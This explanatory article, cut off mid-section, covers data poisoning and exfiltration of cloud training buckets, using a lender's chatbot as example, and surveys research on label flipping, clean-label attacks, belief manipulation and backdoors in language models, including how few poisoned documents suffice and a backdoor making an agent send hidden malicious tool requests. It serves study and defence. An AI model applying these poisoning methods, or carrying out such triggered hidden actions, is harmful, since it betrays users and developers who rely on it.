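# Training data poisoning and the theft of sensitive data from cloud training buckets

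## What is a training bucket, and what are poisoning and exfiltration?

A training bucket is a cloud storage container that holds data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Cloud storage sits on computers that a provider such as Amazon or Google runs and rents out, and people and programs reach it over the internet. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change how the resulting model behaves. Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without authorisation. Both can happen to the same bucket, sometimes through the same stolen password, but they do different damage and need different repairs.

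Most of the vocabulary comes from two public references. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, which rewrote the entry on training data poisoning in July 2026. The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and leaves break-ins at the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity, while ATLAS covers both.

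In this section's example, a lender wants a support model, an AI program that answers customers' questions about loans and repayments. It has 100,000 transcripts of past conversations between customers and staff, which contain names, addresses and account details. These are all personal data, also called personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one. A transcript with the name deleted may still be personal data if it mentions a street, a loan amount and a date of birth.

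### From a conversation to a deployed model

The lender starts with a model that another company has already pretrained. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can write or even read that much text, so developers scrape it from a wide range of public sources.

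Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a particular job. The lender's 100,000 transcripts are fine-tuning data. In the training process that Vassilev and colleagues give as an example, pretraining uses plentiful, low-quality raw text from the internet, while fine-tuning uses a small number of carefully written example answers. Developers may then add human judgements about which of two answers is better.

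They reach the model in several steps:

1. Collection. The lender's chat software saves each conversation, and another program turns recorded phone calls into text.
2. Cleaning. A program drops duplicates and empty sessions. Staff or an outside contractor mark which replies were good enough to imitate.
3. Storage. The cleaned files go into the training bucket.
4. Fine-tuning. A training job, which is a program that runs for hours or days on rented machines, reads the files and adjusts the model's parameters.
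5. Deployment. After testing, the lender puts the model in front of customers. Their new conversations may become material for the next round.

The bucket sits between cleaning and training. Many organisations would have at least two, one for raw transcripts and one for the cleaned set. Data can stay there for months after anyone last looked at it. If someone edits a file in the cleaned bucket, the change comes after all the checks made during cleaning, and the training job will read the altered file unless it runs checks of its own.

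Vassilev and colleagues also point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. The lender is a typical case. It controls its own transcripts, but it has never seen the trillions of tokens used to train the model it started from, and it may have hired a contractor to mark replies.

### Buckets, identities and permissions

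A bucket works roughly like a very large folder. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls anything stored in a bucket an "object", which can be any kind of file, such as text, a photo or a video. The lender might store each transcript as its own object or pack thousands into one. The bucket's owner can control who may create, delete and list objects, view access logs, and choose the region of the world where the data is physically stored.

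Every request to a bucket comes from an identity, which may belong to a person or to software. Software needs its own identity because training jobs may start when no employee is available to log in. Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, a reference page on identity and access management (IAM), distinguishes user accounts, which represent humans, from service accounts, which are for "a machine workload rather than a person". According to Google Cloud, service accounts have no password and can't be used to sign in through a browser.

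A person or program proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a key or a token. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, engineers can attach a service account to a rented machine, so that the applications on that machine act under the account's name, or they can create a key for the account and use it in any environment to obtain access tokens. This makes the key convenient but also dangerous, because a thief can use it from their own laptop. People and other service accounts can sometimes act as a service account too, so more people and programs may be able to get into a bucket than its list of authorized identities shows.

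After authentication establishes a caller's identity, authorisation determines what that caller may do. According to AWS, a caller with valid credentials still needs permission from the owner of the account or the bucket to access stored data. Owners usually grant permissions in a policy, a written set of rules specifying which identities may take which actions on which objects. The root user, the master identity of a whole AWS account, is an exception because it holds every permission.

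Reading and writing are separate permissions, and AWS lets owners grant them separately. Read permission lets an identity open objects and copy them. Write permission lets it add objects or replace existing ones. A sensible arrangement for the lender might look like this:

| Identity | Permission it needs | What a thief with its credential could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat software | Write raw transcripts | Plant false transcripts |
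| Cleaning program | Read raw transcripts, write cleaned ones | Copy the raw set and alter the cleaned one |
| Training job | Read cleaned transcripts | Copy the cleaned set |
| Data analyst (a person) | Read cleaned transcripts | Copy the cleaned set |
| Administrator (a person) | Everything, including changing permissions | Copy, alter, and let others in |

Poisoning data inside the bucket requires write permission, and exfiltration requires read permission. A credential can have one without the other. A thief with the chat software's credential could plant invented conversations but not read the real ones, while a thief with the analyst's login could copy the whole cleaned set but not change it. In practice, many credentials carry both permissions, often because granting both was quicker. MITRE lists stolen credentials as a way into AI systems and notes that they may give an attacker write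 access to the data and models used in development or production.

### Poisoning as an attack on integrity

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they damage. Integrity means that data and systems remain as their owner intended. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the data.

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It usually causes what they call an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system perform its intended task badly and produce output that suits the attacker. For example, if planted transcripts train the lender's model to let callers who sound upset skip the security questions, a fraudster can get past those questions by sounding upset.

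MITRE defines poisoning more broadly. Its current entry covers adding, removing or modifying samples, altering labels, and manipulating the processes that gather data and feedback. The older wording, still used in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, covers only modifying the data or its labels. Under the current entry, deleting every transcript in which the lender's staff refused a suspicious request would be poisoning, even though it would leave no false record to find. A campaign of fake thumbs-up ratings would also be poisoning if the lender uses ratings to choose which replies the model should imitate.

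Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning under availability as well as integrity, because an attacker may simply want to make the model useless. They also list one form of it, the backdoor (a learned behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose), under privacy. Attackers still usually aim to change the model's behaviour, and that kind of poisoning matters most for the lender.

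MITRE warns that behaviour learned from poisoned data may persist in the trained model after the data is no longer accessible. Training stores that behaviour in the model's parameters, so deleting the false transcripts from the bucket does not remove it. The lender would have to retrain from clean data or go back to an earlier version of the model. This is a large part of why poisoning is worse than ordinary file tampering, which an administrator can reverse by restoring the file.

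An attacker can poison the data without access to the bucket. MITRE gives two routes for poisoned data: the attacker gets into the training pipeline directly, or the data arrives already poisoned through a supplier or public source. The easiest route into the lender's data may be its customer chat, where anyone can pose as a customer and type whatever they like. If the lender saves the conversation and later trains on it, the chat software will write the poisoned record into the bucket with its own valid credential. A dishonest worker at the contractor that marks the replies could do something similar, and so could anyone who edits a public dataset that the lender mixes in. Bucket permissions don't block poisoned records that arrive through an authorised program.

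### Exfiltration as an attack on confidentiality

Exfiltration breaches data confidentiality, which Vassilev and colleagues define as the protection of sensitive information from unauthorised access and disclosure. MITRE uses "exfiltration" for the stage of an attack in which the adversary steals "AI artifacts", which include datasets and models, or other information about the AI system. MITRE lists object stores, the type of storage that includes buckets, among the common places where attackers look for material to steal.

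MITRE distinguishes two kinds of exfiltration. In exfiltration "via cyber means", the attacker copies files by methods that would work against any company, such as using a leaked key. In exfiltration through the model's interface, the attacker questions the finished model and recovers private training data from its answers, without touching the bucket. This works because models can memorise some of their training data. The NIST taxonomy concentrates on leaks through the finished model and mostly leaves out theft with a stolen key. For the lender, a copied bucket would be a much larger loss, because the attacker would have all 100,000 transcripts, complete and in order, but someone who relied on the NIST taxonomy alone could conclude that training data escapes mainly through the model.

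Copying leaves the original files in place, so the training job runs as usual and the model behaves exactly as it would have otherwise. The lender might learn of the theft only from its access logs, if it kept them, or from the thief. It also can't make a customer's address secret again after the theft, whereas an altered transcript still has a correct version somewhere.

Each attack can also make the other easier. Vassilev and colleagues observe that attackers who cannot modify training data may still gain from seeing it, because knowledge of a system makes stronger attacks possible. MITRE likewise notes that thieves may take data to prepare later operations. A fraudster who has read the lender's transcripts knows how its staff greet customers and phrase refusals, and can write false records that look like the real ones.

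### Three things that resemble poisoning

Some bad data is accidental, as when a member of staff quotes the wrong late fee for a year or a faulty program swaps the labels "approved" and "declined". The model learns these errors as readily as planted ones. The NIST definitions require deliberate action by an adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that come from flaws in design or implementation. Mistakes and attacks can look the same in the bucket, since a transcript with the wrong fee is identical whoever is to blame. The lender can respond to a mistake by fixing the process and correcting the records, but after an attack it has to assume that someone is trying to avoid detection and that there may be other bad records it has not found.

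False text can also reach a chatbot without any training. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model before it answers. If the lender's chatbot looks up fees on a help page and someone puts a false fee there, the chatbot will give the wrong fee that same day, although its parameters have not changed. MITRE calls this "RAG Poisoning" and lists it as a separate technique, though the name is easy to confuse with training data poisoning. RAG poisoning is much easier to repair. Once the lender corrects the page and removes the old copy from the search system, the next answer should be right.

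The last related attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the model instructions, whereas a planted help page may contain only false facts. The attacker might type the instructions into the chat, or hide them in an email or web page that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can mistake a sentence in a document for an order from the operator. An injection works on a model that is already trained, for as long as the text remains in its input. MITRE says the effects can persist throughout a session. Poisoning changes the model itself, so it affects every session until someone replaces the model.

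The same text can play more than one of these roles. A false web page might mislead a search-connected chatbot today and end up in another company's pretraining data next year. It becomes a poisoned record only once it is in the training data, and only if its author meant to change how a model behaves.

### Who would want the lender's transcripts

A fraudster has the clearest reason to alter the training data, because a support model that skips an identity check or reads out account details to the wrong person can make them money for as long as it stays in service. A rival might prefer a less noticeable change, such as making the model describe the lender's own loans as a poor deal. An employee with a grievance may only want to cause trouble. MITRE also has an entry for attacks with this motive, in which the attacker corrupts part of a dataset to reduce trust in it and make its owner waste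 resources correcting errors.

The thieves would mostly be different people. A criminal could use the names, addresses and account details to impersonate customers to the lender or to other banks, sell them, or demand money for not publishing them. A competitor might want the transcripts to train its own chatbot, since good training data, as MITRE notes, is costly to collect and annotate. Most thieves would see the 100,000 files as a customer database, though the lender itself is likely to think of them as raw material for a chatbot.

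## How does a malicious record change what a model learns?

Training searches for parameter values that minimize a model's average error on its training records. It doesn't check whether a record is genuine. If someone plants 250 false transcripts among the lender's 100,000 real ones, the training job adjusts the parameters to fit those as well.

### What training minimises

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one record. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. With $n$ clean records and $m$ poisoned ones, training minimises the average:

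$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;z_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta;\tilde z_j)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $z_i$ is a clean record, $\tilde z_j$ is a poisoned record, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single record. With a poisoning rate of $p=m/(n+m)$, the same average is $(1-p)$ times the mean loss on clean records plus $p$ times the mean loss on poisoned ones. For the lender, $p$ is 250 out of 100,250, or about 0.25%, so the clean transcripts carry about 99.75% of the weight.

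Poisoning a quarter of one percent of the records can matter because fitting the poisoned records doesn't always mean fitting the clean ones worse. Training moves the parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a handful of records. When clean and poisoned records give different answers to the same input, their steps partly cancel, and the model mostly learns the answer given by the larger group. But if a poisoned record concerns something that no clean record mentions, no steps counteract it, and a model with billions of parameters usually has room to fit both the clean and the poisoned records.

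### The attacker's problem

The attacker cannot set $\theta$ directly. They can only choose records and let someone else's training job do the rest. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as a two-level optimisation, one problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{D_p\in\Delta}\;A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(D_p)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(\theta;\,D\cup D_p)$$

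The right-hand part is ordinary training on $D\cup D_p$, the clean data $D$ combined with the poisoned records $D_p$, which produces the model $\theta^*(D_p)$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $D_p$ from $\Delta$, which contains every set of records they could insert without being caught. $\Delta$ may be limited to sets up to a certain size, or to records that look natural. The attacker's loss $A$ is low when the trained model does what they want.

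For an attacker who wants to ruin the model, $A$ is low when the model makes many errors on ordinary examples. For a more careful attacker, Cinà and colleagues define $A$ as the sum of two losses. The first is the model's loss on ordinary examples with the right answers, and the second is its loss on the examples the attacker cares about, scored against the answers the attacker wants. Keeping the first loss low keeps the model useful, so its owner has no reason to look closer.

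Finding the most damaging set of poisoned records takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate set means training a model on it. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) did this for the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. The best boundary shifts smoothly as one training point moves, so they could calculate how to alter a planted image of a handwritten digit to cause more errors. In their example runs, with 100 training images, one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and acknowledged that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic.

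Deep networks have no such boundary, so *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the nested problem, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for solving it. An attacker targeting the lender might skip the mathematics and write transcripts that show the behaviour they want the model to learn. This would be crude, but much of the research on language models uses records made in roughly that way.

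### Label flipping

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label but not the example. A dishonest worker at the contractor that labels the lender's transcripts could swap the labels on calls where staff waived a security question. The model would then learn to copy replies that the lender had meant to exclude.

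Large networks can learn wrong labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, then failed on new data. The effect on a model depends on which labels the attacker changes. Label flipping tends to lower overall performance, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and a test with correct answers would show the drop. If the attacker flips labels only on one rare kind of record, most other answers should stay the same.

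False labels can plant a backdoor as well as cause errors. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes a way to do this without altering any images. The method records how a model's parameters change as it trains on ordinary backdoor records, then finds false labels for clean images that change the parameters in much the same way. The paper reports that corrupting 2% of the labels in a standard image dataset made the backdoor work almost every time.

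### Clean-label poisoning

A reviewer who compares each example with its label would catch many flipped labels. In clean-label poisoning, the reviewer would agree with every label because the attacker alters the example, not the label.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, worked with a program that tells dogs from fish. They picked one fish photo they wanted it to misread, then altered a dog photo too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photo $x$ is the one that minimises

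$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where $t$ is the fish photo, $b$ is the original dog photo, and $f$ gives the network's internal representation of an image, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. The first term brings the altered photo close to the fish in that representation. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. A reviewer correctly labels the photo "dog". When the network trains on it, the boundary of its "dog" category moves to take in the altered photo, and the fish photo beside it is swept in too. The fish photo never appears in the training data.

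Shafahi and colleagues repeated this with 1,099 different target photos, adding one poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones each time. All 1,099 attacks worked, while accuracy on other photos fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. But the conditions favored the attack, because only the network's last layer was being trained, and it had more adjustable weights than there were examples, so it could fit every one of them. When they trained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time. Training had changed that network's earlier layers so that they placed a poisoned image back among the ordinary members of its class.

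Small changes are harder to hide in text than in pixels. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that hides them in text used to train language models, as a defence for people who publish text and don't want others to train on it. The program rewrites the question in each question-and-answer pair, keeping the wording natural and the meaning close to the original. It leaves the answer unchanged, so a person checking the answers would find nothing to correct. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten pairs did worse at the underlying task in general, rather than making one chosen mistake.

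### Backdoors

A backdoor record pairs a trigger, such as a sticker in a photo or an unusual phrase in a conversation, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns to behave that way when the trigger is present and normally otherwise.

In *BadNets*, the best-known early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small square, bomb or flower onto copies of street-sign photos and added them to the training data, with the altered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network misread more than 90% of stop signs that carried one of these triggers. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow note on it.

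Some groups of neurons in the network became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as before. This is consistent with the model having spare capacity, which would let it learn to detect the trigger with little change to its other behavior.

Clean records help a backdoor work by showing the model what to do when the trigger is absent. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, found that clean examples kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger. The limit was roughly equal numbers of each, and with more poisoned examples than clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden. An attacker therefore benefits from the lender's 100,000 carefully collected good transcripts.

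### Belief manipulation

In belief manipulation, the malicious records are statements, reviews or conversations that favour one claim, such as that the lender charges hidden fees. The model learns to give that claim a higher probability whenever the subject comes up, with no trigger needed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this with preferences between products and with false factual comparisons. They point out that, unlike a backdoor, it can affect every user who asks about the subject.

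Researchers measure the shift by giving a model the start of a sentence or a question, $x$, and comparing the probabilities of two possible continuations:

$$\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

A positive result means the model favours the true continuation, and a negative result means it favours the false one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a close variant in which the two continuations differ only in the names of two competing products or organisations. This comparison detects small changes that would not show in a single answer. "Belief" here means only that the model favours one continuation over the other.

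Answers on other subjects mostly stay normal, but the exceptions may be hard to predict. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found that training on false facts also weakened some commonsense reasoning, while results on tests of helpful and harmless behaviour stayed largely unchanged.

### A toy model that only counts

The difference between belief manipulation and a backdoor is easiest to see in a very simple model. Suppose the model only counts what its training data contains on a subject, and repeats a false claim at the same rate as the claim appears in that data. The attacker contributes 250 records in every case.

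| Clean statements on the subject | False statements | False share of the subject | Poisoned share of records with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 250 | about 1.2% | 100% |

The third column describes belief manipulation. The last describes a backdoor made of 250 records whose trigger never occurs in clean data.

In this simple case, minimising average loss gives the same result as counting. Let $a$ be the number of true statements, $b$ the number of false ones, and $q$ the probability the model gives to the false claim. The total loss is $-a\ln(1-q)-b\ln q$, which is lowest at $q=b/(a+b)$, the share of statements that are false. Records with the trigger have a separate $q$. Clean records don't contribute to it, so $a$ is zero and $q$ is 1 however much clean data the owner adds.

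Clean data therefore dilutes a false claim only if it covers the same subject, and it does not dilute a backdoor. If the web has only 40 accurate pages about a small lender, 250 false ones make up 86% of the pages about it, even in a training set of trillions of tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, which the counting model makes less surprising.

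A neural network departs from this arithmetic because it does not keep a separate count for each situation. It uses the same parameters to handle a question with or without the trigger, so clean training affects both cases. In the counting model, one backdoor record would be enough to reach 100%, but in the 161 training runs in *SilentCall*, no model learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data there was. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, which would produce such a threshold.

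The trigger also affects how readily a model learns a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that require several strings to appear together. With nine strings, the model failed to learn the rule within 10,000 examples in some runs, and with ten, it failed in most. A program that simply counted examples would treat the full combination as a single item, however many strings it contained.

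Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied the strength of a trigger, meaning how far it shifts an input away from normal data. They analysed a single artificial neuron, a model simple enough to solve exactly. If the neuron cannot adapt its internal features to the data, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt them, as modern networks do, the attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The poisoned share still matters in their theory, unlike in the counting model, but much less than older estimates implied. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, although small image networks showed the same pattern.

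False claims don't follow the count either. Churina and colleagues took language models that already knew a set of common facts and trained them further on text about those facts alone, varying how much of it was false:

| False share of the text | Responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Even when all the new text was false, the models did not always repeat it. One likely reason is their earlier training, which is not included when calculating the percentage of false text. Another is that roughly a quarter to a third of responses at each percentage matched neither the true nor the false answer. The models' preferences also changed abruptly, after long stretches in which they barely moved. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the facts with the most evidence behind them would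 be the hardest to change if the models simply counted evidence.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training and count the correct answers. If a share $s$ of the test examples contains the trigger, the overall score is

$$(1-s)\times\text{accuracy without the trigger}+s\times\text{accuracy with it}$$

The lender doesn't know the trigger, so $s$ is probably zero and the second term disappears. Even if two of 2,000 test questions contained the trigger and the model failed both, the score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation.

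Taking the test from the same bucket may make this worse. A random sample of 2,000 of the lender's 100,250 records would include about five poisoned ones, and their reference answers would be the attacker's. The model would get full marks for giving those answers.

In the digit-reading experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and was sometimes lower. In the street-sign experiments, average accuracy was 90.0% for the honestly trained network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, which a buyer might well accept. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might have noticed this drop by comparing the network with an honestly trained one on each type of sign separately.

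Subtler attacks are harder to notice because they have less effect on a model's accuracy on clean data. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, this effect shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison does about a hundredth of the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that models with a backdoor for producing gibberish were indistinguishable from clean models in clean accuracy when the trigger was absent.

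A false belief is easier to test for than a backdoor, because anyone can ask the model about the subject. Testers may still not think to ask about the lender's fees. A backdoor might depend on any phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a tester would have to include the right one and also recognise the model's response as wrong.

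## How many poisoned records does an attack need?

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and adding clean data hardly raises that number. Until late 2025, researchers usually stated the requirement as a poisoning rate, which made large models look much harder to attack. The rate still matters for other goals, such as making a model worse at everything or changing what it says about a well-covered subject.

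### Why larger models looked safer

In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens for every trillion. At a fixed percentage, the number of poisoned tokens grows with the dataset, and developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column below is based on poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average in the experiments described next.

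| Model size | Training tokens | 0.1% of the tokens | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 |
| 550 billion parameters | 11 trillion | 11 billion | about 6.5 million |

If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, someone who could plant 7,000 documents would threaten only the smallest of these models, and developers could make their models safer just by training them on more text.

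Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they trained every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. A given poisoning rate therefore meant the same number of poisoned tokens for every model. They left the effect of model size as an open question.

### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

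The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably worse.

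The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, about 1/600 of the old 0.1% budget. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

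The attack worked about equally well when models of the same size were trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text. This helps to rule out the possibility that two effects cancelled out as models grew, since larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn.

The older results look similar when poisoning rates are converted into counts. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor was clearly effective at rates of 0.001% and above. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, about twice what Souly and colleagues needed. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used shorter poisoned records and measured the effect after further training.

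The figure of 250 applies only to this backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining from three checkpoints, using only poisoned passages. By the last checkpoint, the model had been trained on four times as much clean text as by the first. From each checkpoint, the backdoor worked after about four batches of 1,024 passages, or roughly 4,100 in all. Fewer would probably have been enough if they had been mixed with clean text, because the researchers also found that an attack needs more poisoned passages when each batch contains more of them.

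### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the lender's case. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned records.

They then fitted an equation to the results, where $S$ is the share of triggered requests on which the attack succeeds, $m$ is the number of poisoned records and $N$ is the size of the dataset:

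$$S=0.86\,N^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the number of records needed for a chosen success rate:

$$m=\frac{\ln\!\big(\ln N/\ln(0.86/S)\big)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Dataset size appears in the formula only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four poisoned records, whatever success rate the attacker wants. This is why the researchers call the count "near-constant". They warn that other equations would fit about as well, so the formula summarizes these runs but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

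They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records to pass 80% success. Ninety records make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold. An attacker usually doesn't know this setting, so they would have to plant extra records to be safe.

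### Clean data that comes afterwards

Training on clean records after the poison can weaken a backdoor, though clean records mixed in with the poison do little to stop it. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. Every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

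Training aimed at the bad behaviour works faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on just 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success below 30%. The same kind of training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. The lender would not know that its model had learned to skip security questions for certain callers, so it would have no reason to write examples to correct this.

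### How far the result reaches

In its account of the work, Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers chose gibberish and a change of language partly because both are easy to measure during pretraining. They tested harmful answers only in fine-tuning. They did not test whether a more complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code, needs more documents in pretraining.

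The largest model pretrained in the study had 13 billion parameters. The 550-billion-parameter model in the table above would train on about 42 times as much text. The results give no sign that the number of poisoned records needed would start rising with scale, but nobody has published a test on a model that large.

The experiments also begin with the poison already in the training set. An attacker who posts text on the web has to plant far more than 250 documents, because most of them won't survive collection and filtering. An attacker who can write to the lender's training bucket avoids most of those losses.

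### Other counts, and some percentages

A more complicated backdoor needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden, malicious request to a software tool whenever the system date reached a chosen year. The attack needed at least 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

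Near that threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with identical data, differing only in their random starting conditions, ended with almost the same training loss, but the attack's success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker using close to the minimum number of poisoned records could therefore fail by chance, and an owner couldn't tell from the training loss whether the attack had worked.

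Whether the backdoor stayed hidden still depended on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2% limit.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that aims instead to make a fine-tuned model output its training data. With 100 poisoned records, the share of examples that one model reproduced almost word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. On another model, it stayed between 6.0% and 6.3%. These results are also consistent with an attack needing a nearly constant number of poisoned records, though they cover a small range of dataset sizes.

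In two other experiments, adding more poison helped attacks that had not yet reached their maximum success rate. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on chat models, doubling the poison from 10 to 20 examples raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10% increased the success rate of an attack on a hate-speech classifier from zero to about 60%. Both experiments kept the dataset size fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned records.

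Seddik and Seddik present their theory of trigger strength as a possible explanation for the near-constant count, but it matches the finding only loosely. Because their equations assume unlimited data, they include a poisoning rate but no number of records, so they cannot produce a minimum count. With 250 poisoned documents, the rate falls about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues pretrained. According to the theory, the attacker would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong to compensate. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger and saw no loss of effect. A string that never occurs in clean text may already be much stronger than necessary.

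### A theory of damage to the whole model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text as the poisoning rate rises. They did not measure whether a backdoor worked. For a poisoning rate $p$, they compared the perplexity of a poisoned model on clean text with that of an otherwise identical clean model, and found an approximate power law:
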